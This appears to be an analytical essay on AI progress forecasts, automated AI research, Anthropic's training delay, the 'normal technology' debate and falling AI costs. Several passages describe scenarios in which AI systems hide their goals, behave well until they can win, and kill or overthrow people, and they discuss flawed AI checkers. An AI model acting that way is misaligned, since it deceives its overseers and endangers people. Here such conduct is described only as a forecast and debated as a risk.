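*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents the feedback argument as a story. The fictional company OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research during 2027, while its AI systems learn to hide their goals. In one ending, the company keeps racing ahead and the systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it abandons the suspect system and builds one whose reasoning people can read.

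The forecast behind the story predicted that it would take eight months to go from an AI that could do all the company's programming to one far better at AI research than any person. In the forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which requires an r of about 2 in the formula above. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of anything faster at roughly 20%.

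The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrects faults in the group's earlier timeline model, which assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, left out the computing time that experiments need, and had a bug that exaggerated how much early systems would speed up research. With these corrections and some new estimates, the date for a superhuman programmer at median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

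The new model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI first takes over programming and then what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. More programming raises that rate only until the company runs short of computing time, so taste matters most in the later stages.

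Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and let β be the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With hardware fixed, better taste alone makes progress accelerate if m is greater than β, so m/β corresponds to r. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, similar to the row for r = 0.8. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Growing hardware adds to progress in every case, so the systems can still become superintelligent even if the feedback is weak.

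METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a similar result with 8 adjustable numbers instead of the AI Futures Project's 33. In most of its simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, such a speed-up by that date had a chance of under 4%. They all now expect that by the end of 2027 a company will be able to do AI research without its human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

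A forecast that gave a 4% probability to what happened is not a reliable guide, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. The group's forecast dates have moved several years later and then most of the way back in nineteen months. But the latest error was to underestimate acceleration, so it gives people worried about losing control no reason to worry less.

### Less time and more to check

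Faster progress matters for safety because finding and fixing flaws takes calendar time. Testers have to notice odd behaviour, trace its cause, retrain the model and test it again. If that takes three months, then at the recent pace the developer's newest model will be three months of progress ahead of the one the testers studied. At ten times that pace, it will be the equivalent of two and a half years ahead, and the fix may no longer work.

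The amount of work to check also grows. In Davidson and Houlden's starting point, 30 copies at 30 times human speed do 900 hours of thinking every hour. Running day and night, they do about 150,000 hours a week. A person reviewing 1% of one week's output at human thinking speed would need almost nine months of full-time work.

Checking work is often quicker than doing it, especially for code with good tests, and AI can do much of the checking. But then people have to trust the AI checker. If it is a copy of the system it is checking, it may have the same flaws or aims.

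In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities might soon outpace people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. Jurkovic thinks that if the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months.

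### Why the systems would have harmful aims

A large, fast AI workforce threatens its owners only if its aims conflict with theirs. Karnofsky deliberately set aside whether it would have such aims, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people kept building AI systems that would try to overthrow them. He argued that anything able to defeat humanity should be alarming even before anyone knows its aims. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't show how likely AI systems are to have harmful aims.

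One reason to expect AI workers to have aims their developers did not intend is the way models are trained. Developers adjust a model's parameters until it behaves well in training, but they do not write its aims into those parameters, and quite different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that the aims need not be hostile. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any large project, so a system could come into conflict with people while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless.

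Developers might also fail to notice the problem. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, an older statement of the company's thinking, compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's. The comparison fits systems well beyond human ability better than it fits the human-level workers Karnofsky describes, which would be hard to check mainly because there would be so many of them.

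None of this proves that the AI workers' aims would be harmful, and informed people disagree widely about the odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Amodei believes that careful training, testing and oversight can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. It is unclear how well they would work on systems that do most of the research on their own successors.

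### Anthropic's six-week delay

By late 2026 these concerns were affecting AI companies' decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company then had, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work.

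The next day, the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the delay's length. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The number is so small because the delay stops one training run while research continues. In the group's model, capability depends on effective compute, and in the majority of simulations most of the progress comes from software. Anthropic's researchers, and the AI systems that help them, can keep running experiments through December, and the January run can use what they find. The main loss is that the researchers work for some weeks with a slightly weaker assistant than they would have had.

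To target the feedback loop directly, Amodei also proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how long such waits would delay the automation of AI research and white-collar work if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

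| Wait for each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

These waits slow progress more than the pretraining delay does because they apply to one model after another and keep each out of the research that would produce the next. They still add months rather than years because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

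All these estimates come from a forecasting group whose model had badly underestimated the speed-up a month before, so the exact number of days is not very reliable. It also doesn't capture everything Anthropic gained, since the company still got six weeks to protect its parameters from theft and improve the model's alignment. If dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date but in a better-guarded and better-tested system, the delay may have been more useful than a postponement of 2 or 3 days implies.

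How much more delay is needed depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China. If he is right that many years are needed, a delay of six weeks or four months would make very little difference.

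## The view that people and institutions set the pace

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much delay would make AI safe, but both care about when dangerous systems will exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that date matters much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI does good or harm only when people use it, and that societies take decades to absorb a powerful technology. The word "normal" has confused many readers, since the essay's examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet.

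People who hold this view accept that AI's capabilities will keep rising, though they doubt that test scores measure usefulness. They mainly dispute the last two premises of the argument for serious harm, which concern how much damage the systems could do and how slowly defences would adapt.

### Why each stage has its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new model to its effects into four stages, which they restate in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages in turn with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who create simple apps, and "extreme personalization". Trends in cost, speed and benchmark scores mostly describe the first stage.

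Products take longer because they have to be reliable as well as capable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which yields better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because safety limits how much a company can expand its testing in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in medicine, where a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this passage before disputing their essay.

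Individuals then have to change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. But use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a single product release can remove some of the delay at this stage.

Reorganising work is usually the slowest part of adopting a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out these changes by experiment, so a cheaper or better dynamo would not have helped much.

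The comparison is weak in one respect. Unlike a dynamo, an AI system might help a company rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff, which would speed up the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slowest. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the technology. Companies guard their data, much of what they know is unwritten, and societies restrict experiments on people. These are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't show that it will last as long as electrification did.

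### The 2026 version of the argument

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, announced a nonprofit to study these bottlenecks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the models' development. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster and more efficient.

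They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. The 2025 essay gave this possibility little space, and the guide conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such automation happened.

This makes the normal-technology view hard to refute with news about models. Some people who were disappointed by GPT-5 in 2025 became more sympathetic to the view, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it, because it had never depended on progress stopping. By the same reasoning, the AI proofs of 2026 aren't evidence against it.

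### Tasks that a computer can mark

Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result, as it can with a formal proof or a program that must run faster. Developers can then let a model try many times and reward its successes. A computer can't check open-ended work in this way. A researcher, for example, has to choose a promising question, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach has failed.

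The distinction also affects forecasts, because benchmark designers need tasks they can score. In law, testing whether a model sorts requests into the right area of practice is easy. Grading a legal filing is much harder because good lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating the preparation of filings would change the profession far more. A trend in benchmark scores may therefore be accurate but mostly cover the work that is easiest for models to learn.

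The main evidence for the gap is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits to answer each question. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

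The agents did all the engineering without human help, and some of their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never received an acceptance. They usually responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

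Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the study, acknowledges that their well-known position could have influenced it. They recruited collaborators with other views, and some of them disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had simply become stuck on an early idea. Other results support the study's conclusion, including METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful.

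All this is decent evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that the gap is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to give successive models comparable open-ended projects. Kirgis and colleagues plan to do this, starting with newer models such as Claude Fable 5.

### What the view implies about risk

If harm comes from how models are used, then access, deployment and defences matter as well as capability. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudster who uses a model to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The model has no information about whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences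 are screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

They apply similar reasoning to loss of control. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, they argue, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They also argue that organisations can limit a system's permissions, log its actions and install automatic cut-offs without first working out how to give it the right aims. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question.

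This kind of probation would catch clumsy systems, but Karnofsky's scenario concerns systems that behave well until they have a real chance of winning. Their good records would earn them more responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that better AI also improves the tools for detecting it. Whether detection keeps up with deception is an empirical question that the history of electricity does little to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although governments might be most tempted to skip the probation there.

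Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, payments to people who report security flaws, and help for defenders who want to use AI. These measures are useful whether a dangerous model arrives in 2027 or 2037, so a government doesn't need to settle on a forecast before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, or restricting who can have powerful AI, because it relies on a single barrier and concentrates power in a few companies. They admit that making AI widely available might help a society cope if AI is a normal technology, but could also make an uncontrollable system harder to contain.

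### Attackers and slow defenders

A criminal gang can try a new model on the day it comes out because it doesn't need approval from a procurement department. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that institutions will slow AI's effect on jobs, but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

In their answer, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They argue that the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. Software that finds security flaws at superhuman scale has been freely available for years, and it became a standard defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan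 acknowledge that such transitions were not painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet.

This concession weakens their position more than they acknowledge, because the strongest evidence that AI will transform the economy slowly is also evidence that some defences will come late. If institutions are slow to adopt technology, then hospitals, schools and small government agencies will be slow to adopt defences, while attackers face no such delay. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that these organisations are at real risk and that the US government has a poor record on resilience.

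Proponents of this view have a better argument against the alternative of restricting access to AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Restricting releases can give defenders those months, which helps if they use the time to fix their systems. To gain much more time, a government would probably have to license open-weight models, control access to closed ones, and keep tightening the rules as capabilities spread.

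### Laboratories as their own first customers

An AI company can skip most of the four stages when it uses its own model. It doesn't need to sell anything or win over a regulator, and its staff are already experts. If AI's first major effect is to speed up AI research, slow adoption by everyone else won't delay that effect.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The table shows the result when s is 100.

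| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 42% | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

The authors conclude that even a hundredfold speed-up would have only a small effect if many hard bottlenecks remain. But the effect grows very quickly as the human share shrinks. The first row matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress in late 2026. That figure is equally compatible with a lasting bottleneck in research judgment and with an early point on the way to full automation, and the formula can't be used to tell which is right. Repeated tests of open-ended research would therefore be much more informative than another record on a coding benchmark.

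A developer that uses a new model internally also skips the probation described above, and may give the model access to code and computing power before any customer has tried it. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait deliberately restores a delay at this stage.

Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, accept part of each side's case. They find it quite plausible that automated research would make AI systems vastly better very quickly. That doesn't settle what those systems could then build, and almost nobody has studied how hard particular technologies would be to develop, even with a billion expert AI workers. They found only one public analysis of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double it in weeks. If he is right, building things in the physical world may sometimes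 be much faster than the history of electrification suggests.

### Adoption in 2026

Adoption figures can support both sides because they often measure different stages of adoption. By one estimate, 40% of US adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend on each. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, for instance, rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

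More recent figures suggest that use is becoming more intensive. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents has risen sharply. He puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Their combined revenue is very large for two young companies, but it is a little under a thousandth of world economic output. Revenue also understates growth in use when prices are falling. If the price of work of a given quality falls 13-fold each year, a customer who spends the same amount each year gets 13 times as much of that work as the year before.

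So far the wider economy looks ordinary. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Thompson agrees about jobs because GDP growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures count against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but they are little evidence for or against a feedback loop inside AI companies, which could be well under way before it affected national statistics.

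### Observations that would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor have made some testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use. A fair test would therefore have to specify in advance which tools the human team may have.

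A clear win for AI in such a test would count against this view, as would agents that regularly produced research good enough for a top conference, or large productivity gains in hospitals and law firms that had barely reorganised. On misuse, the strongest evidence against it would be lasting damage to organisations that had good defences and had used the same AI tools, because resilience would have failed where it should work best.

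The opposing view would look weaker if several new generations of models kept breaking benchmark records while failing at open-ended research. It would also look weaker if AI companies gave their agents more and more work but progress stayed at about twice its old pace, because the remaining human work would then be the bottleneck. Another year of ordinary employment figures would be much weaker evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor told forecasters from the AI Futures Project that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". That could be true of most workplaces even if AI research had changed radically.

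## How fast the cost of a given performance is falling

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that AI is getting cheaper, but published estimates of how fast range from twofold to 900-fold a year. After two years, a price that falls twofold a year is a quarter of the original, while one that falls 13-fold a year is 0.6% of it. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Some measured the price per token and others the price of a finished answer, and some tracked only the cheapest model that reached a given performance while others tracked every model on sale.

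### Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The detailed data start in 2023, but Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence suggests the cost had been falling at a similar rate since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

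Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also fell unevenly over time. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Measurements taken a few months earlier would have shown almost no trend on that benchmark.

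How long ago models first reached a performance level matters even more. The price of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when models first reach it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something no competitor offers, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down quickly.

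This pattern explains much of their most striking example. In early 2025, an OpenAI model they call o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. The price fell about 81-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only 47-fold over the same period. But the example starts when models had only recently reached that score, which is when the price falls fastest. If the quarterly fall slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, the price drops about 136-fold in the first 18 months.

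A price cut may explain the remaining factor of about five. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that OpenAI reduced Luna's price by 80%, a factor of five, after launch. If the $0.0004 reflects the lower price, the drop would have been 145-fold without the cut, close to what the general pattern predicts. The choice of example may also contribute, since it is natural to illustrate a trend with one of its most dramatic cases.

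The name of the older model needs a correction or at least a footnote, because the example probably refers to o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. Roodman and Bye date the model to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released o3-mini, and the full o3 came out in April. If the example does refer to the full model, the same fall took about 15 months and was even steeper.

Other new performance levels have become cheap just as quickly. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the consultant Benjamin Dichter, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines nine evaluations, with a third of the weight on multi-step tasks. A score that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold fall. Dichter wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and find which had reused shared datasets. This cost a little over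 $100 in August and would have cost several thousand dollars in March. He expects any given performance level to become 100 times cheaper in about a year. That forecast assumes the rapid early fall will continue, but Epoch AI's data suggest that it usually slows.

### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye find that the price of thought has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These multiples compare how often prices halve. While the cost of DNA sequencing halves once, the price of thought halves four times. Converting the multiples back into yearly rates makes them easier to picture:

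| Technology | Approximate yearly drop | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | 13-fold | 3.3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Computing | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15-fold | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1.05-fold | 15 years |

The figures cover very different periods. TechSpot notes that the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973, while the battery figure covers 33 years. A long average includes slow stretches that may not appear in a few years of AI data. The products differ too. A kilowatt-hour was the same thing in 1973 as in 1900, but new performance levels are continually added to the AI average, and those get cheaper fastest.

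Neither difference is large enough to change the ranking. Even for a level of performance that AI first reached two years ago, the cost falls 4.7-fold a year, much faster than the average for DNA sequencing. The comparison is much less useful for judging how long the fall will last. The cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions because it kept falling for some 60 years. At 13-fold a year, the cost of AI would take a little over ten years to fall that far.

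### Why other studies find different rates

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the trend with a regression, a method that fits one equation to many data points. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The price here is the cost of running the whole benchmark. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), so moving from 90% to 95% counts for more than moving from 50% to 55%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a given score. The price therefore falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls 5.3-fold each year.

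The main results leave out any model that an earlier model had already beaten on both score and price. AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models |

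The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval extends below 1, so it is consistent with no fall in cost. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the arguments about hacking and automated AI research depend much more on performance in software than in science exams.

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure lies inside the interval for AIME and just above the one for GPQA Diamond, so the two studies disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. They also cover different periods, as Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out Luna and the sudden drop on FrontierMath. They found a similar effect of newness, with prices falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

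The most extreme estimates come from an earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, who reported in 2025 that prices for various levels of performance on six benchmarks had fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their own estimates are lower: they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, they omit the unusual early years of the market, and they use the price of running the whole test, whereas Cottier's team used the price per token.

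Measuring the cost of the whole test rather than the price per token makes a big difference for models that reason at length, because they use many more tokens per answer. Jean-Stanislas Denain acknowledges this in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), where he calls the token-price study less than ideal evidence. He adds that it is probably also vulnerable to contamination, which happens when test questions leak into a model's training data.

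The twofold yearly fall at the low end is Zhu's quality-adjusted figure. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while the other studies follow the best deals, so its lower figure doesn't contradict theirs. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, good value or not, their estimate of the yearly fall for GPQA Diamond dropped from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold, with an interval that included rising prices. So only buyers who keep switching to the best offer get the very fast falls. A hospital with a three-year contract, for example, may see little of them.

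The choice of benchmark adds considerable uncertainty. When Zhu removed the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original estimate. All the studies of fixed performance depend on test scores, so a similar error could affect any of them.

I would therefore not put much weight on whether the yearly figure is 8 or 13.

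The evidence supports a range of roughly 5 to 13 for someone who always buys the best deal, and higher figures for a level of performance that models have only just reached.

### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in cost among hardware, algorithms and competition. They start with open-weight models because any company with suitable hardware can sell access to them, so competition should keep prices close to running costs. Hardware accounts for part of the fall in these prices, since the cost of a given amount of computing drops by about 30% a year, or 1.4-fold. They attribute the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Dividing the rate of decline for all models by the rate for open-weight ones gives a rough figure for competition.

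| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Both benchmarks give about the same figure for algorithms, which is some reason to trust it. The figure for competition is much less reliable because it is one uncertain estimate divided by another.

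Chip data support the hardware figure. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes almost all of the fall in token prices to software and model design rather than hardware. Du also finds that the trend changed in May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens and started a price war. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du infers that OpenAI's price reflected market power, since no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. That is plausible, but DeepSeek may also have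 had a more efficient model or accepted a loss.

The split matters for forecasting because competition can remove a profit margin only once. A company that charges three times its costs can cut its price threefold, but after that it has to lower its costs to cut further. Algorithmic progress has no obvious stopping point, and AI systems may help to find better algorithms.

### The rising price of the best result

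Fixed levels of performance are getting cheaper, but the cost of running the record-holding model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. To see how much of the progress in scores went with higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the trend twice, with and without the cost of running the test as a variable. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, including cost lowered the estimated yearly gain from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second.

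The same adjustment for cost had much less effect on other benchmarks, reducing the yearly gain by about 15% on AIME and 20% on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding benefited from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers and doesn't directly make it more expensive to run. These are correlations in small samples, and adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond.

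List prices show a similar split between the top and bottom of the market. Du finds that the price of cheap models halves about every 1.1 years, while the most expensive ones show no clear downward trend. But Du defines the top tier partly as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so models drop out of the tier when they become cheap, and its prices can hardly show a large fall. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* gives better evidence of the split. It reports that a single OpenAI announcement widened the price gap between the company's cheapest and most expensive models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. An 80% cut at the bottom, with no change at the top, would have this effect.

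### Whether long reasoning stays expensive

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks the rising cost of the best performance is a lasting problem. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but if an answer takes 100 times as many tokens, users have to pay for those tokens every time.

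Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more training compute. Ord says companies could afford increases on that scale only because they started from a very low base, and that most future gains from reinforcement learning will have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

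Denain accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first, but he doubts that they stay expensive. Developers can distil the reasoning of big models into small ones and train models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold a year. Denain also considers the 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and newer methods of reinforcement learning may give better returns.

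To show how quickly an initial cost can shrink, he imagines that copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. The table applies several rates of decline to his example. In the last row, the rate starts at 75-fold a year, slows steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, and then stays constant.

| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
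|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
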